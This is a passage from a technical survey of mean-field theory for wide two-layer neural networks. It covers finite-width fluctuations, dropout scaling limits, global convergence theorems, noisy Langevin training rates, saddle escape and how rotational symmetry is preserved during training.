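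### How large are the deviations, really?

The bounds so far are worst cases. A central limit theorem describes the typical deviation instead. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved one for stochastic gradient descent, with smooth bounded activations, bounded data and a number of steps proportional to N. Let ρ_t^N be the distribution of the N trained neurons. Over any fixed time,

ρ_t^N ≈ ρ_t + ω_t/√N,

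where the correction ω_t is Gaussian. It obeys a linear equation,

∂ω_t/∂t = ∇·(ω_t ∇Ψ(θ; ρ_t)) + ∇·(ρ_t ∇∫U(θ, θ′) ω_t(dθ′)) + noise.

The first term carries the existing deviation along with the flow. The second term describes feedback, in which a deviation changes the network's output and therefore the force on every neuron. The noise comes from the random choice of examples. With step sizes of order 1/N, it has the same order in N as the initial sampling error.

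A deviation of order 1/√N in the output need not change the risk by that much. Write the output as f + g/√N, where f is the output in the limit. Then

R_N = E[(y − f)²] − (2/√N) E[(y − f)g] + (1/N) E[g²].

The middle term can be of order 1/√N until the limiting network f fits the target. It then vanishes, and the risk is of order 1/N.

The feedback can also shrink g itself. Under gradient flow on the exact risk, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derived the equation

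∂g_t(x)/∂t = −E′[H(x, x′; ρ_t) g_t(x′)] + E′[H(x, x′; ω_t)(y′ − f(x′; ρ_t))].

The kernel H(x, x′; ρ_t) is positive semidefinite, so the first term damps the deviation. The second term shrinks as the limiting network approaches the target. Without the damping term, the equation would describe the deviation of the independent twins. The formal argument implies that the real network's mean-square deviation is no larger than that of its twins.

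*A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues, 2020) makes this picture rigorous for gradient flow on a fixed training set. It proves, in several settings, that the long-time deviation is at most the error from drawing N fresh neurons from the final distribution. If the limiting network fits the training data exactly, the deviation eventually vanishes on the 1/√N scale. These results take N to infinity before letting time grow, so they do not bound the error of a given finite network. They also require twice-differentiable activations, which again rules out ReLU. The sampling error depends on the mean squared output weight, so Chen and colleagues suggest penalizing it during training.

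The hand-solved example shows this recovery with fixed output weights. Suppose all weights start very close to zero, with each sign equally likely, and p is the share of positive weights. Gradient flow then gives A(t) = 1 − exp(−pt/2). In a network of 10,000 neurons, p typically differs from ½ by 0.005. The resulting gap in A peaks at about 0.004, at t = 4, and then shrinks to zero. The positive weights keep a small error, because they end near 1/p instead of 2. If p = 0.505, they end near 1.98, but there are slightly more of them, so the output still converges to the correct value.

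### A test on a rugged function

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden tested the predicted dependence on width with the energy of the spherical 3-spin model, a standard model of disordered magnets. The target is

f*(x) = (1/d) Σ a_pqr x_p x_q x_r

on a sphere of radius √d, where the sum runs over all triples of coordinates and the coefficients are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The number of peaks, valleys and saddles of this function grows exponentially with d.

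For d = 5, the experiments used networks of N = 16 to 256 neurons, each a Gaussian bump. With Gaussian neurons, the gradient of a suitable loss could be computed directly, without sampling data. The squared error, measured on a million random points, fell faster than 1/N as N increased.

For d = 10 and d = 25, they trained networks of sigmoid neurons by stochastic gradient descent, drawing new points at every step. Each step averaged over a batch of N/5 points for the first two million steps, and over (N/5)² points for a further 200,000. At N = 256, the batch grew from 51 points to 2,621. They enlarged it because, according to their analysis, a batch size proportional to N^(2κ) leaves an output error of order N^(−κ), with no gain beyond κ = 1. For both values of d, the final squared error, measured on 100,000 points, scaled as 1/N.

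This matches the rate of random sampling but falls short of the full recovery that the same analysis predicts under favourable conditions, where the output error shrinks to order 1/N and the squared error to order 1/N². The average signed error, taken separately over the regions where the target is positive and where it is negative, did fall as 1/N.

The exponent is the same in every dimension, but the constant factor may differ. In 25 dimensions, a network of 1,024 neurons reproduced the target well along great circles of the sphere, and a smaller network was less accurate. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden point out that a grid with only two points per axis would need 33,554,432 points. That comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because the target is a cubic polynomial with 2,925 distinct terms and the network has 27,648 parameters.

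### A different training rule can have a different limit

Practitioners rarely use plain gradient descent. A common modification is dropout, which at each step switches off every neuron with probability 1 − q and multiplies the outputs of the others by 1/q, so that the average output stays the same. Theorists have usually explained its benefit as a penalty. Averaged over the random choice of neurons, dropout adds

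((1 − q)/(qN)) ∫ E[φ(x; θ)²] ρ(dθ)

to the squared error. For q = ½ and N = 5,000, the coefficient is 1/5,000, so in a wide network this penalty nearly vanishes.

Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, worked out what remains. They study gradient descent on a fixed training set with bounded, smooth neurons. The limit depends on how the step ε and the keep rate q scale with the width:

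| Step ε | Keep rate q | Limit for wide networks |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | fixed | At each step, a share q of the neurons jumps by −(ε/q)∇Ψ |
| tends to 0 | much larger than ε and 1/N | The ordinary mean-field equation, with no trace of dropout |
| tends to 0 | proportional to ε, much larger than 1/N | Neurons jump at random moments in continuous time |
| much smaller than 1/N | proportional to 1/N | The mean-field equation with the penalty |
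| proportional to 1/N | proportional to 1/N | Random jumps, random forces and the penalty together |

Chizat and colleagues prove the first four limits and derive the last one informally. The penalty remains only when the steps are of order 1/N or smaller, and they consider training with such small steps impractically slow. Anyone who wants the penalty's effect can add it to the loss directly and take larger steps.

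In the third row, ε/q tends to a positive constant c. Each neuron stays still for a random time with mean c, then jumps by −c∇Ψ. The neuron distribution still evolves deterministically, but unlike in gradient flow, neurons can jump over a narrow barrier, so mass is not conserved locally and the distribution does not obey a continuity equation.

In both jump limits without a penalty, the network's output at each step is the same as if all neurons were switched on. Dropout then amounts to computing the full gradient, scaling it up, and applying it to a random subset of neurons. Chizat and colleagues compared this simpler rule with dropout in a network of 5,000 neurons, using the same random choices for both. Individual neurons followed similar paths under the two rules but separated later because the width was finite. They also trained 4,000 ReLU neurons to distinguish two classes of MNIST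 digits, using a logistic loss that the theorem does not cover. The simpler rule performed nearly as well as dropout and accounted for dropout's faster start. Adding an independent random choice of neurons when computing the output did not improve performance and sometimes worsened it.

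## When does training reach the lowest possible risk?

Even if training follows the mean-field equation closely, the network will be poor if the equation leads to a poor one. Training gets stuck when Ψ is flat at every neuron but lower in some region that no neuron occupies or will enter. Starting with neurons in every direction can prevent this. Adding noise can also help, because it keeps moving neurons into the empty regions.

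### A start that surrounds the origin

Chizat and Bach take the first approach. Their theorem relies on homogeneity, a scaling property of the neuron. A ReLU neuron with a trained output weight, φ = a max(w·x, 0), is 2-homogeneous, meaning that multiplying its parameters θ = (a, w) by a positive number c multiplies its output by c².

Suppose that the loss is convex and smooth, that the neurons are 2-homogeneous, and that the support of ρ₀ is bounded and separates a small sphere around the origin from a larger one. "Separates" means that every continuous path from one sphere to the other meets the support. Then, by the theorem, if ρ_t converges in the Wasserstein distance, its limit is a global minimizer of the risk. The uniform distribution on a sphere satisfies the support condition. A finite set of neurons does not, because a path can pass between them. But if the initial distributions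 of finite networks approach ρ₀, their risk still tends to the minimum as N and t go to infinity, regardless of which grows faster.

The kink in ReLU requires the signed-square parameters described earlier. For bounded activations such as the sigmoid, only the output weight scales, so it is enough to start all output weights at zero and draw w and b from a distribution whose support is the whole space. The theorem needs some parameter that scales, so it does not cover Mei and colleagues' failed run, in which the neurons had no output weights.

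### Why the flow cannot settle at a bad fixed point

The proof is by contradiction. For 2-homogeneous neurons, Ψ(cθ; ρ) = c²Ψ(θ; ρ). Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives θ·∇Ψ = 2Ψ, so a moving neuron satisfies

d|θ|²/dt = −2θ·∇Ψ = −4Ψ(θ; ρ_t).

A neuron therefore grows exactly where Ψ is negative. Suppose ρ_t converges to a fixed point ρ_∞ that is not a minimizer. Then Ψ(·; ρ_∞) is zero at every neuron but negative in some other direction. Consider the cone of all θ with

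Ψ(θ; ρ_∞) < −η|θ|²

for a small positive η. Neurons move downhill on Ψ, so at the edge of the cone they turn inwards, provided that the slope there is not zero. (Chizat and Bach need a technical assumption to choose such an η, and they consider it harmless in practice.) Once ρ_t is close to ρ_∞, the same holds for Ψ(·; ρ_t). Any neuron in the cone then stays there, and |θ|² grows exponentially. If a positive share of the neurons does this, the average of |θ|² goes to infinity, which is impossible if ρ_t converges in the Wasserstein distance.

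It remains to show that the cone still contains neurons at this late stage. A neuron at the origin would never move, because ∇Ψ is zero there, and the flow moves the other neurons continuously. A shell of neurons that surrounds the origin at the start therefore surrounds it at every later time, however distorted it becomes, and every ray from the origin still crosses it.

In the hand-solved example with target |x|, training that started with only positive weights ended at A = 1 and B = 0. At that point, Ψ is negative for neurons with negative w and positive a, but no neuron had negative w. If the output weights are trained, any share of neurons with negative w grows according to dB/dt = B(1 − B), so the bad fixed point is unstable.

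### What the theorem does not provide

The theorem assumes that ρ_t converges. The risk never increases, so it always approaches a limit, but the distribution might keep changing, or its weights might grow without bound. Chizat and Bach consider it unexpected, almost adversarial, for a bounded gradient flow not to converge, but they could not rule it out under interesting assumptions.

The theorem also gives no convergence rate. In the same example, B takes 4.6 units of time to reach ½ from 0.01, and 13.8 from one in a million. The time depends on the share of neurons that start in the right region, and the theorem requires only that some do. This share can be tiny in high dimension. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one in 10¹⁶ directions lie within 45 degrees of a given one. A network of practical width will almost certainly start with no neuron that close, so a guarantee based on covering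 every direction could require an impractically large width.

Experiments give much better results than this. Chizat and Bach tried to recover five spikes from a blurred, noisy signal by moving particles that play the role of neurons. They failed with six particles but succeeded with 10 and with 100. They also compared training with a method that fixes the particles on a grid and optimizes only their output weights, which is a convex problem. The number of particles the grid needs grows exponentially with the dimension. On several synthetic problems, moving particles needed only slightly more than the minimum number.

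### Neurons without exact homogeneity

Many networks now use smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, which resemble ReLU but do not scale exactly. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extend the theorem to these. Their argument uses only the output weight. Write g(w) for the correlation between the network's error and a neuron's activation, with the offset counted as part of w. Then Ψ = −a g(w), and

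d(a²)/dt = 2a g(w) = −2Ψ.

An escape region for ρ is a set of parameters that contains an open set and in which neurons that start there keep Ψ below −η, for some η > 0, as long as ρ_t stays close to ρ. If a share p of the neurons is in such a region at time t₀ and ρ_t stays close to ρ from then on, the average of a² is at least 2ηp(t − t₀) at time t. When p is positive, this bound grows without limit, so ρ_t can't converge to ρ. Starting from a distribution with full support, such as a Gaussian, ensures that p is positive, because the flow never completely empties an open region.

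The hard part is to show that every non-minimizer has an escape region, and Petit and colleagues do this in three ways:

| Activations | Where neurons escape | Main conditions, besides convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, tanh (one output) | Large a, with g(w) above a threshold | The inputs have a continuous, fast-decaying density |
| GELU, SiLU, softplus | Both a and w large, where the activation looks like ReLU | The inputs have a density, which excludes a finite training set |
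| Tanh, GELU, SiLU | w close to a peak of g² | The peak is non-degenerate; finite training sets are allowed |

The first row includes a correction by Petit and colleagues to Chizat and Bach's proof for bounded activations. The proof has to control neurons whose hidden weights go to infinity, where the slope of g approaches zero and a small disturbance might reverse its sign. The corrected argument needs an additional assumption. The other two constructions also work for networks with several outputs. The third covers a single attention layer with many heads, if one trains the product of each head's key and query matrices as a single matrix. All these results assume that training converges. They also require technical properties of g at every non-minimizer, which nobody knows how to verify in general.

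### Rates for smooth distributions

To get a rate, suppose that the target is itself an infinitely wide network, with neuron distribution ν. The risk then becomes a squared distance between ρ and ν:

R(ρ) = ∬ U(θ, θ′) (ρ − ν)(dθ) (ρ − ν)(dθ′).

Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, begin with a simplified model. The parameters lie on a torus, a box whose opposite faces are joined, and U is the inverse of the Laplacian raised to a power, (−Δ)^(−s). A larger s means a smoother interaction. To see what s does, let ν be uniform and let ρ_t = ν + σ_t with σ_t small. To first order, the mean-field equation becomes

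∂σ_t/∂t = −(−Δ)^(1−s) σ_t,

so a ripple with k waves across the box decays at the rate (2πk)^(−2(s−1)). For s = 1 all ripples decay at the same rate. For s = 2, a ripple with ten waves takes 100 times as long to decay as a ripple with one.

The case s = 1 is the Coulomb interaction between electric charges. If ρ₀ and ν have bounded densities that are at least α > 0 everywhere, the square root of the risk falls at least as fast as exp(−αt), even if training starts far from the target. Chizat and colleagues also prove exponential convergence when ρ₀ has empty regions, because these fill exponentially fast. In their experiments, convergence was no longer exponential when ν had empty regions.

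For s > 1, the guarantee is local, so training must start close enough to ν. Both densities must again be bounded away from zero. The initial density must have γ square-integrable derivatives, with γ more than half the dimension, and ν must have γ + s such derivatives. The risk then falls polynomially, at least as fast as t^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)) up to a constant. Smoothness matters because it limits the error in fine ripples, which decay most slowly. The exponent is the best possible for an initial density of this smoothness.

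ReLU networks with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere behave like the case s = d/2 + 1, where d is the number of inputs. For these networks, the theorem concerns the distribution of mass over neuron directions. It requires an even d, non-negative output weights, a small initial risk, and densities that are positive everywhere and take the same value at u and −u. If the initial density has γ ≥ d/2 derivatives and the target density has γ + 1, the risk falls at least as fast as t^(−(2γ+d+2)/d). For 100 inputs, the initial density needs at least 50 derivatives and the target density at least 51, and these minimums guarantee a rate of t^(−2.02). The constants and the definition of "small" depend on the dimension in an unspecified way, so the exponent alone doesn't determine how soon the risk becomes low. This is apparently the first guarantee of local convergence for a target with a continuous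 distribution of neurons, since earlier ones covered targets made of a few neurons.

The restriction to a nearby start may reflect a real limit of training. Chizat and colleagues point to known examples of finite ReLU networks with strict local minima that are not global. But they observed global convergence in all their experiments, including those on ReLU networks with two inputs and 800 neurons.

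### Noise makes convergence a conclusion

The starting distribution matters much less when training includes noise. Mei and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that with noise and weight decay, ρ_t converges to the unique minimizer ρ* of the free energy F from any initial density with finite free energy, even one concentrated in a small region. They assume the conditions of their approximation theorem and that V and U have four continuous derivatives.

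ρ_t converges because F is bounded below and falls whenever ρ_t is not at a fixed point. The rate of fall must therefore tend to zero, which drives ρ_t towards the only fixed point, the Boltzmann density ρ*. This limit is biased because ρ* minimizes F rather than the risk. Mei and colleagues bound the risk of ρ* by the lowest risk of any finite network plus a term of order D/β, provided that the weight decay is small enough. Noise disturbs each of the D parameters, so β must grow in proportion to D to keep the noise's contribution to the risk small.

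Theorem 5 applies this to actual networks. For any tolerance η, if β is at least a constant times D, there is a time T after which noisy stochastic gradient descent comes within η of the lowest regularized risk, with high probability. T does not depend on the width, but the proof uses the finite-time approximation bound, so it requires a width of at least C₀ exp(C₀T) D and correspondingly small steps.

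The theorem does not specify how large T is. Mei and colleagues write that their proof suggests T = exp(O(D)) in general, and that one can construct examples where T stays constant and others where it is exponential in D. If T = exp(D) and C₀ = 1, the required width exceeds 10⁶⁴ even for D = 5. Mei and colleagues add that in highly structured problems the relevant dimension can stay constant while the number of inputs grows.

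The exponential arises because a noisy particle typically needs a time of order exp(βh) to climb a barrier of height h. In the hand-solved example with λ = 0.01 and fixed output weights, weights that all start positive settle near 0.98. To become negative, a weight has to pass through zero, where Ψ_λ is about 0.0048 higher than at 0.98. The factor exp(βh) is then about 120 for β = 1,000 and about 7 × 10²⁰ for β = 10,000.

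### A rate from the logarithmic Sobolev inequality

Theorem 4 gives no rate, but later work on mean-field Langevin dynamics does. Let p_t be the Boltzmann density for the potential at time t, proportional to exp(−βΨ_λ(θ; ρ_t)), and measure the gap between ρ and p by the relative entropy

KL(ρ | p) = ∫ ρ log(ρ/p) dθ.

The density p satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant α if, for every density ρ,

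KL(ρ | p) ≤ (1/(2α)) ∫ |∇ log(ρ/p)|² ρ dθ.

In words, a density ρ far from p must have a noticeable slope relative to p. The constant α is tiny when p has two well-separated peaks, because ρ can have the right shape at each peak but the wrong fraction of its mass there. Such a density is far from p, yet log(ρ/p) is flat almost everywhere. The two clusters that cannot exchange neurons are the noiseless version of this problem.

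Suppose the inequality holds for every p_t with the same α. The formula for the fall in free energy then gives

dF/dt = −(1/β²) ∫ |∇ log(ρ_t/p_t)|² ρ_t dθ ≤ −(2α/β²) KL(ρ_t | p_t).

Because the risk is convex in ρ, the remaining gap F(ρ_t) − F(ρ*) is at most KL(ρ_t | p_t)/β. Combining the two bounds,

F(ρ_t) − F(ρ*) ≤ exp(−2αt/β) [F(ρ₀) − F(ρ*)].

Chizat proved this exponential convergence in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022), and Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki proved it independently with the same technique. The result requires convexity in ρ, which does not directly help plain gradient descent.

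The inequality also changes the effect of finite width. Without it, errors can feed on themselves, and the bounds grow exponentially with training time. If the dynamics instead shrink an existing error Δ at a rate r while sampling keeps adding new error at a rate δ, then roughly

dΔ/dt ≤ −rΔ + δ,

and Δ never exceeds the larger of its starting value and δ/r. A propagation-of-chaos bound of this kind is called uniform in time. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (2022) established one for a convex risk, and Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics*, extended the result to training with momentum. In their version, the N-neuron system converges exponentially, up to a small error, at a rate that does not depend on N.

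For noisy gradient descent with finite steps, Suzuki, Wu and colleagues (2023) bound the free energy per neuron in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics*. Their bound combines an exponentially decaying term, an error from the step size, and a width error proportional to β/(αN), none of which grows with training time. According to *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), most such bounds rely on the dynamics approaching a unique, stable limit exponentially fast, so they do not carry over to training without noise.

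### Low noise is slow

These guarantees are only as good as α. If |Ψ| never exceeds B, the standard estimate that Suzuki and colleagues use is, in the present notation,

α ≥ (βλ/2) exp(−4βB).

The guaranteed rate 2α/β is then λ exp(−4βB). For B = 1 and β = 10, the time scale is about 2 × 10¹⁷/λ. The width error also contains 1/α, so the width required for the guarantee grows by the same exponential factor. Keeping the bias from noise small requires β to grow with D, which brings back the factor exp(O(D)). The bound is a worst case, and actual training may be far faster, but barriers in the potential do slow training down.

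One could start with strong noise and reduce it gradually. Chizat proves that if the noise level 1/β falls like c/log t, with c large enough, the dynamics reach the minimum of the original objective, which has no entropy term. But reaching a noise level τ on this schedule takes time exp(c/τ), so halving the final noise squares the running time.

Suzuki and colleagues found a faster schedule for classification. They halve the noise in each round and train almost to convergence before starting the next one. For losses such as the logistic loss, the potential flattens as the loss falls, so the barriers shrink along with the noise and α stays above a fixed value.

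They applied this to sparse parity, in which the label is the sign of the product of k of the d input coordinates. With n examples the error is of order d/n, so the number of examples needed grows only linearly in d, while kernel methods need at least order d^k. The fixed value of α still depends on the relative entropy between a good network and the Gaussian distribution that weight decay and noise alone would produce. Their bound on this relative entropy grows in proportion to d, so although the method needs few examples, the guaranteed width and number of steps are both exp(O(d)). A fully general guarantee can be expected to involve some exponential computation, given the NP-hardness result for convex neural networks.

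### Pushing the flow off a saddle

Noise can also be added only when training stalls, rather than at every step. In *Hessian-guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Escaping Saddle Points*, Yamamoto, Kim and Suzuki (2025) run the ordinary flow until the root-mean-square slope of the potential falls below ε. They then move every neuron a short way along a random smooth vector field. This field is drawn from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the square of the objective's Hessian, so it tends to point in directions of strong curvature, including those in which the objective curves downwards. If the objective does not fall by about δ³ within time of about 1/δ, the algorithm stops and returns the distribution from before the move.

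This procedure reaches, with high probability, a point where the slope is at most ε and no curvature is below −δ. The time needed is of order

ΔF (1/ε² + 1/δ⁴),

up to logarithms, where ΔF is the initial gap to the minimum. Ordinary descent lowers the objective at a rate of at least ε², which accounts for the first term. Each successful push gains about δ³, so there can be at most ΔF/δ³ of them, and each takes a time of about 1/δ. The endpoint is close to a global minimizer only if the objective is "strictly benign", meaning that every point with small slope and no strong downward curvature is near one.

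For the squared risk of a two-layer network, this result adds less than it seems to. If every neuron moves from θ to θ + hv(θ), the second derivative of the risk at h = 0 is

2E[(∫ ∇φ(x; θ)·v(θ) ρ(dθ))²] + 2∫ v·(∇²Ψ)v ρ(dθ).

The first term is never negative, so any downward curvature must come from the second term. But the Hessian that Yamamoto and colleagues use corresponds to the first term alone, and they assume that the second term vanishes at stationary points. A cluster of neurons at a saddle of Ψ violates that assumption. Their method is for objectives that are not convex in ρ, such as the risk of a three-layer network with a linear last layer.

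Their guarantees also concern the infinite-width flow. Kawata, Nitanda and Suzuki (2026), in *Finite-Sample Approximation of Hessian-Guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, analyse a network of N neurons instead. They also note that a zero slope does not by itself make the second term vanish. Over a fixed time, the flow contributes an error of order N^(−1/2) and the pushes contribute one of order N^(−1/4), up to arbitrarily small powers of N. Downward curvature along the path amplifies earlier errors and upward curvature damps them, so errors that grow in an unstable region can shrink later.

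The theorem requires a bound on the accumulated curvature and a fixed schedule with a bounded number of pushes. The original algorithm decides when to push as it runs, and Kawata and colleagues leave that case open. They verify the curvature condition in a one-dimensional model with a single push. In that model, N particles track the flow up to time N^(1/8) with an error of about N^(−3/16). For 100 million particles, ignoring constants, the error is about 0.03 up to time 10.

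## Why does rotational symmetry survive training, and what does it save?

The general guarantees for noisy training may require a time exponential in the number of parameters per neuron. Rotational symmetry makes these guarantees more useful by lowering the problem's effective dimension. If rotating the inputs leaves the learning problem unchanged and the neurons start with no preferred direction, their distribution stays rotationally symmetric under the mean-field equation. The whole distribution can then be described using one or a few numbers per neuron, such as the length |w|.

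### A rotated solution is again a solution

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection about the origin). Q preserves inner products, so Qw·Qx = w·x. A neuron φ = aσ(w·x + b) therefore gives the same output if Q acts on both its weight vector and its input. Let Qθ denote the neuron with weight vector Qw and the same a and b, and let Qρ denote the distribution of Qθ when θ is drawn from ρ.

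Suppose that (Qx, y) has the same distribution as (x, y). For a target y = f*(x), this holds if the input distribution is unchanged by Q and f*(Qx) = f*(x). Then Qx can replace x inside any average over the data:

V(Qθ) = −E[y φ(x; Qθ)] = −E[y φ(Qx; Qθ)] = −E[y φ(x; θ)] = V(θ).

In the same way, U(Qθ, Qθ′) = U(θ, θ′), and together these give

Ψ(Qθ; Qρ) = Ψ(θ; ρ).

Rotating one neuron along with all the others leaves its potential unchanged. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives Qᵀ∇Ψ(Qθ; Qρ) = ∇Ψ(θ; ρ). For an orthogonal matrix Qᵀ is the inverse of Q, so

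∇Ψ(Qθ; Qρ) = Q∇Ψ(θ; ρ).

Suppose a neuron θ follows the mean-field equation, with velocity −∇Ψ(θ; ρ_t). Its rotated copy Qθ has velocity −Q∇Ψ(θ; ρ_t), which equals −∇Ψ(Qθ; Qρ_t). This is the velocity the equation gives a neuron at Qθ when the distribution is Qρ_t, so Qρ_t is also a solution, starting from Qρ₀. If the initial distribution is symmetric, meaning Qρ₀ = ρ₀, then ρ_t and Qρ_t are solutions with the same start. If the equation has only one solution from each initial distribution, they are equal, and ρ_t is symmetric at every time.

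Hajjar and Chizat prove this for a single orthogonal map. Maass Martínez and Fontbona (2024), in *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, prove it for every compact group of transformations, including the group of all rotations of the input space. Their result also covers training with noise and weight decay. Neither depends on direction, because rotations leave the Laplacian (the noise term) and |θ|² (the weight-decay penalty) unchanged.

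### What the argument needs

The initial weight distribution has to be symmetric, but it can be chosen without knowing the data's symmetry. A Gaussian distribution with equal variances is unchanged by every rotation of the weight vectors, so it has whatever rotational symmetry the data have.

For symmetry to survive training, the initial weight distribution must be symmetric as well as the data. In the hand-solved example with target |x|, the symmetry is the reflection that swaps x and −x. If half of the weights start positive and half negative, with mirror-image distributions, then A = B throughout training. Starting with only positive weights breaks the symmetry, and training never restores it.

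The solution from a given start must be unique, because otherwise a rotation could turn it into a different solution with the same start. Uniqueness holds if the gradients of V and U are Lipschitz. For ReLU neurons, Hajjar and Chizat ensure it by using the balanced start |a| = |w|. If training takes finite steps, each distribution explicitly determines the next, so an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent on the exact risk keeps its symmetry without a separate uniqueness condition.

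The training rule must also treat all directions alike. Gradient descent does, because the gradient rotates with Q. Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so the argument fails for it even if the data are symmetric.

A variant of the argument covers targets that change sign. Suppose that f*(−x) = −f*(x), and that the output weights start symmetric about zero and independent of w. Then flipping the signs of both a and w for every neuron leaves ρ_t unchanged, and the network's output is odd at all times. For ReLU neurons without offsets this has a drastic consequence. Because max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z, the output reduces to

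f(x; ρ_t) = ½ ∫ a (w·x) ρ_t(dθ),

which is linear in x. Hajjar and Chizat show that training finds the best linear fit exponentially fast when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. For a complicated odd target this may be a poor fit, but no other network of the same kind could do better, since the even part of its output would only add error.

### Symmetric minimizers

Convexity gives a matching result about minimizers. If we draw a neuron from any distribution ρ and apply a rotation chosen uniformly at random from the group, the rotated neuron has a symmetric distribution, ρ_s. For a finite network and the group of all rotations, this replaces each weight vector with a uniform distribution over the sphere whose radius is the vector's length. The new network's output at x is the old output averaged over all rotations of x.

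All the rotated distributions Qρ have the same risk as ρ, and R is convex, so averaging them cannot raise the risk. For the squared error, the gain is exactly

R(ρ) − R(ρ_s) = E[(f(x; ρ) − f(x; ρ_s))²].

To see this, we expand (y − f(x; ρ))² around the symmetric output f(x; ρ_s). The cross term is proportional to the average of y − f(x; ρ_s) times f(x; ρ_s) − f(x; ρ). Rotating x leaves the first factor unchanged, and the second factor averages to zero over all rotations, so the cross term vanishes.

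In the hand-solved example, the distribution that gets stuck with A = 1 and B = 0 has risk ½. Averaging it with its mirror image gives A = B = ½ and lowers the risk to ¼. This drop of ¼ matches the formula, because the outputs before and after averaging, max(x, 0) and |x|/2, differ by |x|/2, whose mean square is ¼.

Anyone looking for the lowest risk can therefore restrict the search to symmetric distributions. Every minimizer also has a symmetric output, because otherwise averaging would lower its risk, but its neurons can still be distributed asymmetrically. For example, with target |x|, placing 1% of the weights at 100 and 99% at −1/0.99 gives A = B = 1 and zero risk.

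Symmetry of the whole distribution is a much weaker condition than symmetry of each neuron. Maass Martínez and Fontbona illustrate this with the group that only flips signs. An equal mixture of neurons at z and −z is symmetric, although the group fixes only the neuron at zero. Network designers often build in symmetry by restricting each unit to parameters that the group leaves fixed, as in convolutional networks. Maass Martínez and Fontbona give a case in which this restriction raises the lowest achievable risk. When the group contains all rotations, as it does here, the only fixed weight vector is zero, so a network restricted this way could only output a constant.

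### What a finite network keeps

No finite set of non-zero weight vectors has the full rotational symmetry. If it contained w, it would also have to contain every Qw, and these fill the whole sphere of radius |w|. (This assumes at least two inputs. With one input the group contains only a sign flip, and the pair 2 and −2 is symmetric.)

The departure from symmetry can be large in high dimension. Suppose 800 neurons start in random directions in a space of 320 dimensions. In a symmetric distribution, the neurons' mean squared component is the same along every direction. In the random sample, it ranges from about 0.14 to 2.7 times that value, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law for large random matrices. But the extreme directions depend on the sample, and a new input rarely points along one of them. For a typical input, the average over neurons is off by only about 1/√800, or 3.5%, of the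 spread among the neurons' outputs.

A finite network keeps the symmetry in a statistical sense. *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning (2022)* pairs a network trained on rotated inputs with one trained on the original inputs from correspondingly rotated first-layer weights. The two networks stay related by that rotation at every training step. With Gaussian initial weights, both starts are equally likely, so the probability distribution over trained networks is symmetric, even though each individual network is asymmetric.

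The mean-field argument also leaves open whether a small asymmetry stays small. An exactly symmetric start remains symmetric, but the symmetric path can be unstable, meaning that small deviations from it grow. A finite network starts slightly off this path, and the factor exp(CT) in the approximation bounds allows for such growth.

Maass Martínez and Fontbona tested how a network's width affects its symmetry after training. Their inputs and outputs had two coordinates each, the symmetry swapped the two coordinates, and a teacher network of five neurons generated the targets. They trained networks of 5 to 5,000 neurons, repeating each experiment ten times. When the teacher was symmetric and the neurons started as independent draws from a symmetric distribution, the trained neurons were closer to symmetric in wider networks.

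Maass Martínez and Fontbona also compared plain training with two common ways to exploit symmetry. Data augmentation applies random transformations from the group to the training examples, and feature averaging averages the network's output over the group. In the mean-field limit, both give the same dynamics as plain training if the data and the initial distribution of weights are symmetric. In the experiments, the three methods became hard to distinguish at large width. They leave open whether augmentation brings a finite network closer to the limit.

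In another experiment, every neuron started at parameters that the group leaves fixed. Plain training moved small networks away from such parameters, but wide ones stayed close, as Maass Martínez and Fontbona's theorem for the mean-field limit predicts. They call this an effect exclusive to large width, but the rule for rotated gradients suggests a narrower reading. If the group fixes every neuron, it also fixes each neuron's exact gradient, so training with exact gradients would keep the neurons at such parameters at any width. The randomness of individual examples pushes neurons away, and it vanishes in the limit because the step size goes to zero.

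### Two Gaussians with the same centre

Mei and colleagues applied the reduction to a classification task with full rotational symmetry. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The d inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 1 + Δ if y = +1, or 1 − Δ if y = −1. The length |x| separates the classes almost perfectly in high dimension, but each neuron's output depends only on an inner product w·x. The output weights are fixed at 1 and there are no offsets. The activation is −2.5 below 0.5, 7.5 above 1.5, and linear in between.

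For a symmetric ρ, the potential depends only on the length r = |w|, so its gradient points along w. In the limit of infinite width, each neuron therefore keeps its initial direction for ever, and only its length changes. Let ρ̄_t be the distribution of lengths. Using a test function h(r) in the integral form of the mean-field equation gives

∂ρ̄_t/∂t = ∂/∂r (ρ̄_t ∂ψ(r; ρ̄_t)/∂r), with ψ(r; ρ̄) = v(r) + ∫ u(r, r′) ρ̄(dr′).

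Here v(r) is V for a neuron of length r, and u(r, r′) is U averaged over the angle between two random directions. Rotational symmetry reduces the equation from d variables to one. For d = 40, a grid with ten points per axis would have 10⁴⁰ points, while Mei and colleagues solved the reduced equation with 400 moving points on a line.

High dimension simplifies the problem further, because two random directions are nearly perpendicular. For a standard Gaussian number Z, define the mean response m(s) = E[σ(sZ)]. As d grows, the output becomes nearly the same for all inputs in a class. It approaches

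f₊ = ∫ m((1 + Δ)r) ρ̄(dr) for y = +1, and f₋ = ∫ m((1 − Δ)r) ρ̄(dr) for y = −1.

The risk and the potential become

R = ½(1 − f₊)² + ½(1 + f₋)²,

ψ(r) = ½(f₊ − 1) m((1 + Δ)r) + ½(f₋ + 1) m((1 − Δ)r).

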